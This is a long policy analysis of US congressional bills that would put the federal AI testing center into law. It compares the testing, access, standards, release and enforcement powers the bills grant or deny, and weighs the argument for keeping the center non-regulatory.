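# Testing Body or Regulator: The Powers Congress Would Give the US AI Institute

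## The federal AI testing center and the powers a regulator has

The United States government tests advanced AI models through a small office in the Commerce Department. The office began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. Much of the work has continued through both changes, so this report uses "the center" for all three.

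The center focuses mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. Its staff test them for abilities that could threaten national security, such as skill at cyberattacks or at designing biological weapons. Testing a model before its release is called pre-deployment evaluation. Developers submit to it under voluntary agreements, which no law requires them to sign.

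Since 2024, members of Congress have introduced bills to write the center into law. Most would let it test models and publish voluntary standards, but not make or enforce rules. People usually summarize this by saying the center would not be "a regulator", but that word covers several powers, and a government body can have one without the others.

### NIST and its voluntary standards

The center sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal government's measurement laboratory. NIST was founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and took its present name in 1988, according to IEEE's *NIST*. Its work extends to atomic clocks, mammograms and semiconductors. NIST's archived *About Us* page describes the agency as "non-regulatory". In practice, this means it cannot make binding rules, approve or block a product, or penalise anyone.

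NIST mostly produces reference material, test methods and written standards. The standards are voluntary, so a company that ignores one breaks no law. The AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's guide to handling the risks of AI systems, is voluntary too. NIST also coordinates the technical standards work of other federal agencies, but Standards Portal's *U.S. Standards System* explains that it gives them guidance and has no control over what they do.

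A voluntary standard can become binding if a body with the power to require compliance adopts it. For example, NIST publishes a list of security requirements, Special Publication 800-171, for computer systems that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. NIST cannot make any company follow the list, but the Defense Department writes it into its contracts and enforces it, so military suppliers that handle such information must comply or give up the work. A regulator can also make a NIST standard binding by writing it into a rule, and Congress can do so by statute.

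The center has taken a step in this direction for AI. NIST lists a memorandum between the center and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluating AI systems during federal procurement. A test that decides whether the government buys a product gives the tester some influence over the seller, even without legal power. But it affects only companies that want to sell to the government, and it does not stop them from selling to everyone else.

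### Origin, names and place in government

Sources date the center to 2023 or to 2024, and much of the confusion comes from the Commerce Department's own releases. On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed an executive order on AI, the department announced in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) that it "will establish" the institute through NIST. Sandle and Shepardson (2023) reported the plan the same day in *US to launch its own AI safety institute*. On 7 February 2024, the department named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director. The department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* uses both tenses in one paragraph, stating that the institute "will be established" at NIST and that it "was established" under NIST. The department's May 2024 release, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*,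 describes the launch as a past event.

Journalists date the institute's founding differently. MeriTalk gives 2023, while FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* gives 2024. Associated Press' *Biden Administration Names Director Of New AI Safety Institute* (2024) credits the executive order of October 2023 with establishing the institute. That account looks the weakest of the three, because the Commerce Department's November announcement presented the institute as the department's own creation, intended to support duties the order had assigned to it. The safest account is that Commerce announced the institute in November 2023 and appointed its leaders in February 2024.

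The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the first renaming on 3 June 2025. Lutnick, who had succeeded Raimondo as secretary, complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". He directed the center to focus on what the department called demonstrable risks (cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons) and on assessing foreign AI systems. He also tasked it with representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The voluntary agreements and voluntary standards remained in place.

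The second renaming seems to follow from an order President Trump gave in late September 2026, which told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The order applied to official communications and other non-statutory documents and left the legal definition of the technology unchanged for now, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The center's new name was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. It is fairly safe to infer that the order caused the renaming. The duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place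 of "AI".

It has also become unclear whether the center is still part of NIST. The evidence indicates that it is, even though some of its officials have reportedly begun answering to the White House in practice. When the Commerce Department renamed the center in 2025, its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* said the center "will continue to operate within NIST". In July 2026, after the center's director resigned, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would continue to oversee the center. NIST also hosts the center's current official page, although the page does not repeat the 2025 sentence. In November 2026, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) called the center "an independent division of the Commerce Department", but the same article has the head of the center's "parent institute" serving as its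 acting director, which is hard to reconcile with independence from that institute.

### What a statute would add

The executive branch created the center and can remake it without a vote in Congress, as Lutnick did when he changed its name and priorities. Codifying such a body means establishing it in statute. A secretary who then wanted to abolish it or drop one of its legal duties would have to go back to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), an authorizing law can create or continue an agency for a fixed or indefinite period and set its duties, structure and officials' responsibilities.

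Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and the leading House sponsor of codification, has mainly argued for continuity between administrations. At a hearing that MeriTalk covered, he called it "unhealthy" for each new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that Congress should codify the center. Obernolte emphasized model evaluations, while Kratsios wanted the center to focus on standards. Congress would have to decide in the statute how much weight to give each, or leave the choice to whoever runs the department.

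Codifying the center in law does not in itself give it money or any power over companies. Rulemaking, the power to issue regulations with the force of law, has to come from Congress, and a bill can establish a body without granting it that power.

Congress normally handles policy and money in two steps. An authorization is a law that defines what an agency may do, and it may suggest how much to spend. An appropriation is a law that lets the agency draw money from the Treasury. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) explains that an authorization provides no funding by itself. House and Senate rules call for the authorization to come first, but the Constitution does not require it. Congress can therefore fund an activity it has never specifically authorized, and the appropriation then in effect serves as the authorization.

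Congress funded the center for fiscal 2026 although no statute had established it. An explanatory statement, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, directed "up to $10,000,000" to NIST's AI work through the center. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved an Obernolte bill to establish the center in law and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. If that bill became law, the center would still get no additional money until Congress passed an appropriation. Another House bill, H.R. 8516, would direct NIST's director to set up the center "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text at Bill Sponsor.

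The authorized figure still matters because a specific sum can act as a ceiling. Saturno writes that under House rules, an appropriation above an authorized limit counts as unauthorized, and a member can object to it on the floor. This rule helps explain an exchange reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number.

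### Five powers inside the word "regulator"

When people speak of a regulator, they are often thinking of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has nearly every power a regulator can have. Other agencies have fewer powers, and five need to be considered separately.

- **Testing** is examining a product and reporting what it does. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) crashes cars into walls with dummies inside and publishes the results.
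- **Compelling access** is making a company hand over a product, or information about it, whether or not the company agrees. After a plane crash the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can subpoena an airline's maintenance records.
- **Setting standards** is writing down what a good or safe product looks like. NHTSA sets safety standards that new cars must meet by law. NIST writes standards that companies may ignore.
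- **Deciding on release** is letting a product onto the market or keeping it off. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it.
- **Punishing breaches** is imposing a cost on those who break a rule. The Environmental Protection Agency can fine a factory that pollutes more than its permit allows.

Agencies combine these in quite different ways.

| Body | Tests products | Compels access | Sets standards | Decides on release | Punishes breaches |
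|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The center | Yes, by agreement | No | Voluntary only | No | No |
| NTSB | Yes, after accidents | Yes | Recommendations only | No | No |
| NHTSA | Yes | Yes | Binding | No | Yes |
| FDA, for new drugs | Mostly reviews the maker's trials | Yes | Binding | Yes | Yes, often through the courts |

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the most useful comparison for the center. It can demand evidence that an airline would rather keep private, and it publishes its conclusions. But it cannot ground an aircraft or rewrite a safety rule. The Federal Aviation Administration makes those decisions, and it sometimes rejects the board's recommendations. Congress could similarly give the center a legal right of access without giving it the power to regulate, including any say over which models go on sale.

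NHTSA regulates cars without approving new models before they are sold. Manufacturers certify that a model meets federal standards before selling it, and the agency can order a recall or seek penalties if they are wrong. The FDA does approve drugs before they are sold, but drug companies run most of the clinical trials it relies on. So one body could test AI models and another could decide whether to allow their release.

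The center has the first of the five powers, on terms that developers accept, and the weaker form of the third. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that nobody in the government or at the AI companies "is legally obliged to listen to them". The Commerce Department, which houses the center, has stronger powers. It administers export controls, and in 2026 it used them to block two models from the developer Anthropic. The center's own evaluations seem to have had little influence on that decision.

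A testing body has binding authority if it can make a developer change, delay or withdraw a model, or penalise the developer for refusing. Without that authority, it depends on others to act on its findings. That can work. Britain's AI Security Institute also lacks direct regulatory powers, but Transformer judges that it has more influence across its government than the American center has, partly because its findings feed into the work of agencies that do regulate. Obernolte has a similar arrangement in mind for the United States. He describes the center's evaluations as a "toolbox" for sectoral regulators, the agencies that already oversee particular industries such as medicine or aviation. Those agencies can act only within the powers Congress has given them, and a general-purpose model may not fall under any agency's powers when its developer releases it.

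## What the bills allow the center to do and what they forbid

The four main codification bills would let the center test models that developers choose to submit. None would give the center binding authority or tell other agencies to act on its findings, though Congress could do either in the law that establishes the center. Each bill also contains a clause denying the center some kind of power. The two House bills add a regulatory-use ban, which forbids governments to regulate a developer using information that the developer gave the center. The ban could matter more than the clauses limiting the center, because it restricts agencies that do have power.

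### The four bills side by side

Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young led both Senate bills, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178), introduced in April 2024, and a successor, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952), introduced in February 2026. Representative Obernolte led both House bills, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (H.R. 9497) and the 2026 *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363). He has also put his name to a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which includes a title on governing frontier AI.

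Committees later replaced the full text of S. 4178 and H.R. 9363 with substitute amendments. The *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with large-scale risks from AI, summarizes the Senate substitute. The House committee also amended H.R. 9497, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*, so the introduced text is not the bill's final form.

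| Bill and version | Testing duties | Terms of access | Limits on what a company provides | Power denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4178 (2024), Senate substitute | Assess AI systems and support adversarial testing; a separate program runs tests | Voluntary | Only the company and the center may see confidential content | New enforcement authority |
| H.R. 9497 (2024), as introduced | May evaluate and benchmark AI systems | Voluntary; no company has to share data | No government agency may use it to regulate the company | New enforcement authority for NIST's head; regulatory authority for any agency |
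| S. 3952 (2026), as introduced | Assess AI systems, support adversarial testing, examine safeguards against weapons misuse | Public or voluntarily provided information | Only the company and the center may see confidential content | New enforcement authority for NIST's director |
| H.R. 9363 (2026), committee substitute | Must evaluate AI systems that matter for national or economic security | Voluntary agreements | No publication without consent; no government may use it to regulate the company | Regulatory, rulemaking and enforcement authority for the center's director |

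All four bills let a developer refuse to take part. H.R. 9497 is the most explicit, stating that nothing in it may "require any private sector entity to share data" with the center. *The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024*, the Senate Commerce Committee's summary of S. 4178, says that bill's testing program would not require anyone to disclose information. H.R. 9363 has no equivalent sentence, but it gives the center no way to demand a model.

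The bills differ more in how directly the center would do the testing. As introduced, S. 4178 called for regular evaluations of what models can do, including red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to expose its flaws). The substitute had the center "assessing" systems and "supporting" red-teaming, and S. 3952 keeps those verbs. The Future of Life Institute objected to similarly indirect wording in both 2024 bills. It wanted the center to be able to run tests itself, because companies are unlikely to have all the necessary expertise in-house.

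That criticism was a little harsh on the Senate substitute. Under a separate program, NIST would have worked with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, including autonomous cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. But companies would have chosen whether to take part.

The House wording became firmer over time. Under H.R. 9497, the earlier bill, the center "may" conduct evaluations, while under H.R. 9363 the director "shall" carry them out. The director could therefore have neglected testing under the earlier bill without violating it, but would have to do at least some under the later one.

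### H.R. 9363 clause by clause

H.R. 9363 is also the most specific of the four about what happens to the center's findings. The bill was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 June 2026, two days after the date on an earlier draft. A week later the House Science Committee approved a different version, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The committee described the substitute as making "conforming and technical changes", but a few are substantive.

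| Provision | Draft of 16 June | Committee substitute | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of further authority | (a)(3) | (a)(3) | May cover any change to the center's authority |
| Voluntary agreements | (c)(1)(B) | (c)(1)(B) | Excludes companies located in a foreign adversary |
| Catch-all duty | (c)(1)(H) | (c)(1)(G) | Same wording, but one of the activities it refers to is narrower |
| Advice to the White House | (c)(3) | (c)(4) | None |
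| Optional publication | (c)(5) | (c)(6) | NIST's review procedures now apply |
| Confidentiality and regulatory-use ban | (e) | (e) | Minor |
| Denial of power | (i) | (g) | None |
| Rules of construction | (l) | Removed | Fewer officials and agencies covered by a denial |

**Voluntary agreements.** The director must set up a process through which companies can voluntarily agree to classified or unclassified tests of their systems. The tests would look for risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. In committee, Representative George Whitesides added autonomous AI research and development to this list through the House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026).

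The next clause, (c)(1)(C), requires the director to evaluate systems developed in the United States and in foreign adversaries, and does not mention agreements. The center could therefore buy access to a model on the market, or download one that its developer has published, and test it without asking the developer. But it would need the developer's help to obtain an unreleased model.

These duties mostly apply to "covered" systems, and the director would have 180 days to define the term. The committee dropped "frontier" from the draft's phrase "covered frontier systems" and asked for a definition based on characteristics and capabilities with national or economic security implications. A small model specialized in biology could presumably qualify under the new wording, even if it is far from the frontier in other respects.

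Under a catch-all duty, the director must take any other action the director "determines necessary" to carry out the center's general activities, which are measuring AI risks, supporting the exchange of information between government and outside organizations, and supporting American leadership in AI. The draft would have had the center "ensure" that leadership, a much larger task than supporting it.

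Whenever the president's staff convene agencies to discuss AI policy, they would have to include the center's director. The director could also send assessments and recommendations to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security decisions, without going through the Commerce Secretary. This is the bill's most promising way to get a worrying test result to someone who can act on it. But sending an assessment is optional, and the council would have no duty to respond.

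The director may publish the evaluations that clause (c)(1)(C) requires or keep them private. The committee added that publications should follow NIST's internal review procedures as far as the director finds practicable. Neither version lets the tested company veto the center's own conclusions.

Information that a company gives the center would be exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. The center could not publish the information without the company's consent, and no government in the United States could use it to regulate the company's related activities.

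The section "does not confer upon the Director any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". Its heading, "Prohibition on regulations", overstates its effect. The sentence limits only what this section grants and does not prohibit anyone from regulating AI under another law.

A rule of construction limits how courts may interpret a statute. The three in the 16 June draft would have barred courts from reading the bill as (1) giving new enforcement authority to the Commerce Secretary, the head of NIST or the center's director, (2) giving regulatory authority to any federal, state, local or tribal agency, or (3) changing any existing requirement to report information to an agency.

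The committee removed all three provisions and left only the denial that concerns the center's director. This did not give the Commerce Secretary new power, since deleting a denial of power does not grant one. Removing the rule about existing reports could matter more, because that rule might have helped an agency respond to a company that cited the regulatory-use ban to avoid an existing reporting duty. The agency would still have a good argument, since the ban applies to information provided to the center and not to reports the company owes elsewhere.

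The Commerce Secretary may, but does not have to, study whether to move the center out of NIST or make it a separate agency within the department. The study would also recommend any additional authority for the center. Those recommendations could include the regulatory authority that the bill withholds, but only Congress could act on them.

The other changes in committee mostly concerned what the center would work on. The House Science Committee adopted Representative Bill Foster's amendment on testing standards for AI systems that act on their own toward a user's goal, and Representative Valerie Foushee's amendment on tests that make AI systems easier to explain and interpret. Foushee withdrew a proposal for child-safety assessments.

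### What a denial of power adds

A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and none of these bills gives the center power to make rules or punish anyone. The bills still include a clause denying such power, mainly, it seems, because some of the center's duties are broad enough for someone to read a power into them.

The catch-all duty in H.R. 9363 is the best example of wording that a director could use to claim more power. If several developers refused to submit their models, a determined director might argue that the center cannot measure AI risks without seeing the most capable models, so compulsory access is "necessary" and the catch-all duty authorizes it. A director might also claim that the duty to "evaluate and improve" security measures includes ordering a company to fix its security.

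I expect both arguments would fail even without the denial. The bill sets out a voluntary process for obtaining models, which would be strange if the director could demand them, and courts generally expect Congress to be clear when it grants a large new power. The denial removes what little chance the arguments had. That is somewhat useful to a company deciding whether to cooperate, but the center would have very little regulatory power either way.

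The Senate and House wordings differ less in practice than they appear to. S. 3952 denies the center only new enforcement authority, the power to make companies comply, so a director could claim that the bill leaves room for rulemaking. But the director would still have to find a clause that grants rulemaking power, and the center's stated mission is to help develop voluntary practices.

The 2024 House bill has the broadest denial of regulatory authority. Its section could not have been read to give that authority to any agency at any level of government, while H.R. 9363 mentions only the center's director. Each denial applies only to the section that contains it. Congress could still give the center new powers in a later law, and the Commerce Department would keep the export controls it already administers.

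The denials would not stop other bodies from making the center's work binding. An agency with the right powers could adopt the center's standard for testing AI models, much as the Defense Department does with NIST's security requirements. The regulatory-use ban would not prevent this, because it covers information that companies hand over, not published standards.

### The regulatory-use ban

The ban affects regulators that have no connection to the center. Suppose a state has its own law on dangerous AI models, and a developer tells the center about a serious weakness in its safeguards. Under H.R. 9363, the state could not use that disclosure to regulate the developer's related activities, so the developer would weaken the state's case by telling the federal government first.

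The Future of Life Institute called the 2024 version of the ban "highly risky". It argued that if the center's work revealed a danger that warranted urgent intervention, the ban could prevent the government from using the findings. It also objected that the ban covered every level of government and might put industry interests ahead of public safety. Its criticism applies almost as strongly to the 2026 version. H.R. 9363 limits the ban to activities "related to" the information, but those are usually the activities a regulator would care about.

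The main reply is that without the ban, the government would have less information. Developers can refuse to cooperate, and a company's lawyers may advise against handing over evidence that a regulator could use against it. A regulator loses little if the disclosures it cannot use are ones the company would not have made without the ban. On this view, the ban lets the center learn about dangers and help companies fix them, even if nobody can punish the companies for what they reveal.

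The Future of Life Institute accepts part of this reasoning. It thought the Senate substitute's exemption from public disclosure was appropriate because companies provide information voluntarily. The disagreement is therefore about whether companies will cooperate if they are promised only that rivals and journalists will not see their secrets, or whether they also need a promise that regulators cannot use them.

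There is little direct evidence on whether developers value the ban. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the bill's supporters. This is consistent with developers valuing the ban, but the list gives no reasons for their support, and it also includes two advocacy groups, the Center for AI Policy and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Developers have signed voluntary agreements with the center even though Congress has not enacted such a ban, which suggests that some would cooperate without one, though they might share more if they had it.

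I find the reply persuasive for ordinary flaws but much less so for grave ones. If a company reports a weakness and is already fixing it, the government benefits from knowing and may not need to penalise anyone. But if a company learns that its model is extremely dangerous and intends to release it anyway, the ban protects the company when the government has most reason to act. H.R. 9363 has no exception for grave dangers. Adding one would address this problem, but it would make companies somewhat less willing to submit the models most likely to trigger it.

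The ban also partly conflicts with Obernolte's idea of the center as a "toolbox" for sectoral regulators. A regulator could test a product itself using the center's methods. It could also use the center's evaluation of a model already on sale, if the developer had supplied nothing. But it could not use a developer's own disclosures to the center, which may be the most informative evidence available.

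The bill does not say whether a regulator that finds a lead in a company's disclosure may use its own powers to obtain the same facts. It also does not say whether an agency may use one company's information to write a rule for the whole industry. Such a rule would regulate that company too, so on a strict reading the agency could not rely on the information. The section would expire after five years, and the bill does not specify whether information provided before then would stay protected.

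The Senate bills have a different restriction that could have a similar effect. Under S. 3952, a company decides which of the content it provides is confidential, and only the company and the center may see that content. The section creating the center does not ban regulatory use, but regulators could not use the confidential content because they could not see it. The House bill lets other federal agencies see a company's information but limits what they do with it.

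### A worked example: help with a biological weapon

Suppose H.R. 9363 is law. An American developer signs a voluntary agreement and gives the center an unreleased model and confidential documents about its safeguards. The center finds that the model gives serious help with a biological weapon. The model corrects mistakes that would otherwise stop someone with modest training, and its safeguards are easy to get around.

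#### Who may be told

The center can report a finding to the developer, and its director can include it in assessments submitted to the National Security Council and the White House science office. The center must also consult the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and members of the intelligence community in carrying out its duties, so it could raise the finding with them too. The confidentiality clause restricts publication and regulatory use but does not bar sharing within the government. If the finding is classified, the recipients would need the right clearance.

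The director may also share information with a similar institute abroad, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, as long as that country is not a foreign adversary. Congress would get at least a general account from the Commerce Secretary's required annual report on new AI capabilities that could affect national security, though that report might arrive many months after the test. The bill does not expressly require a warning about a particular model or set a deadline for one.

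The answer would be less clear under S. 3952. The center could not show other agencies the confidential documents, and the developer might claim that the model itself is confidential content. The center could release "aggregated, deidentified information", but the bill does not define the phrase. A warning that some unnamed model can help with biological weapons would be little use to an official trying to prevent the model's release. The Future of Life Institute saw this problem in the 2024 substitute, which used similar language, and asked for two changes: a clarification that the center could still disclose model names and version numbers, and an exception letting the center inform agencies such as Defense and Homeland Security when national security required it.

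#### What may be published

H.R. 9363 lets the director publish an evaluation, but not the information a company provided. The center could probably announce that it had found a model dangerous, but it could not quote the developer's safeguard documents without consent. If the developer had not announced the model, its existence might also be confidential, which would make it hard to publish anything useful before release.

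The publication clause refers to evaluations under (c)(1)(C), while voluntary agreements come under (c)(1)(B), so the developer could argue that the director has no right to publish the results of a test done by agreement. I think this argument is fairly weak, because the center's evaluation of an American company's covered system seems to fall under both clauses. A sensible agreement would settle in advance whether the director can publish. Even with that right, the director would have good reason to withhold the technical details, since they could help someone build the weapon.

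#### Who may act on the finding

The developer can delay the model, strengthen its safeguards or cancel it. If the developer decides to release the model anyway, the center can repeat its warning and recommend action to the White House, but it cannot stop the release or issue orders.

The Commerce Department might try to restrict the model with export controls, as it did with two Anthropic models in 2026. Under H.R. 9363, it could do so again using evidence from sources other than the center's test. If the test were the only evidence, the department would have to show that it was not using information the developer had provided, because an export restriction looks like regulation of the developer's activity.

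Whether it could do so depends on what counts as information provided by the developer. The safeguard documents clearly count. The test result is less certain, because the center produced it but used a model that the developer supplied. The developer would argue that a ban covering only its documents would give it almost no protection, since a regulator would most want the test results.

The text better supports the view that the test result belongs to the center. H.R. 9363 lets the director publish evaluations without asking the company, but requires consent before publishing what the company provided. Those two clauses would conflict if an evaluation counted as company information. If the result does belong to the center, Commerce could rely on the conclusion but not on the confidential documents. A court might disagree, though, and the developer could release the model while the department's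 lawyers were still deciding whether to take that risk.

Once the model was publicly available, the center could obtain it like any other customer and repeat the test. A regulator could use the second result more safely, because the developer would not have provided the model for that test. But the public would also have access by then, and if the developer had released the model for download, no agency could retrieve the copies already made.

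## The case for keeping the center non-regulatory

There are four main arguments for denying the center power over developers. Companies may share more with a body that cannot punish them. Methods for measuring AI risk may be too immature to carry legal consequences. A tester that also enforces would have a stake in its own results. Finally, voluntary standards are easier to revise than binding rules. Sponsors and officials have made parts of this case publicly, and the rest is inferred from their statements.

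### The reasons on record

The sponsors have said little about why their bills include clauses denying the center power. The most direct explanation is in the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, which says that the clause in H.R. 9363 "preserves NIST's nonregulatory role". This is a reason for keeping NIST's existing role, but it does not explain why the role NIST has played for other technologies also suits frontier AI.

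House Science Committee members approved the bill 29-0 without having to defend the center's lack of regulatory power. The committee's *Full Committee Markup* lists seven proposed changes to the substitute text, none of which would have given the center that power. The debate was mostly about money and staff. Roll Call reported that Obernolte proposed lifting a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire, then withdrew the proposal. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee sent S. 4178 to the floor in December 2024 "without written report", according to the U.S. Senate record. Such a report usually explains a bill's clauses.

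House members said more about the general approach at a September 2024 markup, which Tech Policy Press transcribed. Frank Lucas, then the committee's chairman, said the nine bills under consideration "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements". Representative Jim Baird promised that his companion bill, on how developers document AI systems, would not give NIST "any regulatory powers whatsoever". Obernolte said it was critical that the center's standards be "voluntary and consensus based". Babin, who succeeded Lucas, said in the *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the committee knows voluntary consensus standards well.

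The Senate sponsors emphasized innovation and partnership with industry. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, Senator Young said voluntary standards would create "a fertile environment for AI innovation while accounting for potential risks". Cantwell said the bill would bring government and private experts together to promote such standards. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican cosponsor, wanted to make sure government "helps, rather than hinders, technological advancement". Young and Cantwell made much the same case two years later in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Young's office. These arguments support voluntary standards in general but do not address what should happen when a developer ignores one.

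More than 45 technology companies, industry groups and AI safety advocates also asked the Senate to pass the 2024 bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* quotes their letter, in which they warned that without the institute the United States might cede leadership on AI metrics and standards to other countries. They also argued that safety tools would build trust and so speed up adoption. The quoted passages support having a center but give no reason to deny it regulatory power, so an organization that wanted strict regulation could also have signed them.

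Sponsors may also have feared losing Republican votes, though their statements do not give this as a reason. Senator Ted Cruz and a few colleagues resisted even the voluntary version in 2024, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*.

Obernolte has the most developed position, and he does not object to rules for AI developers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte hopes for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill that would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. He seems to want the center to measure and other bodies to regulate. This claim is much narrower than Lucas's, and someone who favors strong AI regulation could accept it.

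### Sharing without fear of punishment

NIST's officials often connect its lack of regulatory power with its good relations with industry. Tabassi told the House Science Committee that "as a non-regulatory agency" NIST prides itself on its partnerships with the public and private sectors. In Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024), Laurie Locascio, then NIST's departing director, described "a pretty seamless relationship" with companies. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, likewise calls NIST's experts a "trusted resource" for leading American developers.

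None of them says outright that companies would share less with an enforcer. That is a reasonable inference from Tabassi's remark, but it holds only if fear of punishment is a large part of what keeps companies from sharing, and if removing that fear would produce more information than a legal demand would.

Developers' behavior gives the argument some support. Elizabeth Kelly, the center's first director, said in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024) that all the leading frontier developers had committed to work with her staff on testing. This shows that a body without regulatory power can get access, though a regulator might have got at least as much.

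Aviation offers a closer test. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration set up a confidential system for pilots and others to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. The agency recognized that people would hesitate to report to the body that could discipline them, so it arranged for NASA, which has no power over pilots' licenses, to collect the reports starting in 1976. NASA removes names before passing on the lessons, and the system still runs today. But NASA does not give the same protection to reports of accidents or crimes, and H.R. 9363 has no such exception for grave cases. AI developers also differ from pilots, who are individuals admitting errors, because they have products to sell and lawyers to advise them.

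The main objection is that a body without power sees only what companies choose to show it. Communications Daily's *AI Safety Institute 'Cultivating Environment of Safety'* (2024) reported that Kelly's staff would rely on companies showing "what's under the hood" but could only encourage them to do so. Many evaluators interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* thought current evaluation practices suit companies better than the public or regulators. Commercial incentives lead large developers to prioritize tests of performance and of problems that could embarrass them. Those problems may not be the most harmful ones, so a cooperative relationship could produce plenty of information that misses the most serious risks.

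Cooperation may also depend partly on the threat of regulation. Hersey (2025), a commentator, in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, interprets developers' continued sharing of models as an attempt to avoid strict American and British rules. If that interpretation is right, a credible promise never to regulate would make companies less willing to share.

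Supporters can reply that testers need more than the model itself to test it well. They may need the developer's engineers to explain how the safeguards work or to provide a version without them. A company facing a legal demand tends to hand over only what the demand lists, especially if it expects a penalty.

This reply is fairly persuasive about penalties, but much less so about whether access should be optional. If Congress gave the center a right of access like the NTSB's but no power to punish, developers would have little more to fear from it than they do now.

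### Immature measurement

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said at the 2024 markup that the science behind AI safety "is in its infancy". She said the field lacked the standards, benchmarks and evaluations to understand how much risk AI systems add. A few weeks earlier, Kelly had told CSIS that even developers could not always explain their models' outputs and that new capabilities kept surprising them.

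Kelly also came closest to offering this as a reason for the center's lack of power. She said frontier models were so new and changing so fast that "we really need to be nimble", and that was why the institute was "not a regulatory organization". Lofgren, by contrast, wanted better measurement in order "to create meaningful governance", which suggests that rules might follow once the science had improved.

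Suppose a law blocked any model that scored above a certain level on a test of how much it helps with biological weapons. The law would work only if competent laboratories got roughly the same score for the same model, and if a higher score meant more danger outside the laboratory. Otherwise, it would block some harmless models and let through some dangerous ones. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly, pointed out that Europe might require a safety score of 10 and the United States a 5, but the numbers would mean little unless both measured safety in the same way.

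The best evidence for caution is the government's first attempt at a threshold. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report on models trained with more than about 10^26 floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic done in training. When Kelly was interviewed nine months later, most models on the market had used about a tenth of that. She was already warning against relying on size, because smaller and more efficient models, such as Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, were improving on scientific benchmarks. She said her staff would look at what a model could do, regardless of how much computation its training had used. A reporting rule tied to that number could have missed some of the models she was most interested in.

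Obernolte raises another difficulty, which better tests would not remove. In MeriTalk's *Obernolte Bipartisan Sector by Sector AI Regulation Is the Way Forward*, he argues that the same model could be "unacceptably risky" in a pacemaker and "completely benign" in a video game. On this view, the medical device regulator should decide whether the model is safe enough for a pacemaker, using methods from the center. This approach works well when the harm comes from a model's mistakes in a particular product, but less well for weapons, since a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous wherever that person can use it.

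Critics can answer that somebody has to decide whether to release a model, however poor the tests are. If the government cannot act on immature measurements, the decision falls to the developer, which profits from a release. The Ada Lovelace Institute contrasts AI with pharmaceuticals, where regulators set the evidence of safety and effectiveness that companies must provide. If a drug company cannot produce good evidence, the FDA does not approve the drug, whereas weak evidence about an AI model usually makes it harder for the regulator to act.

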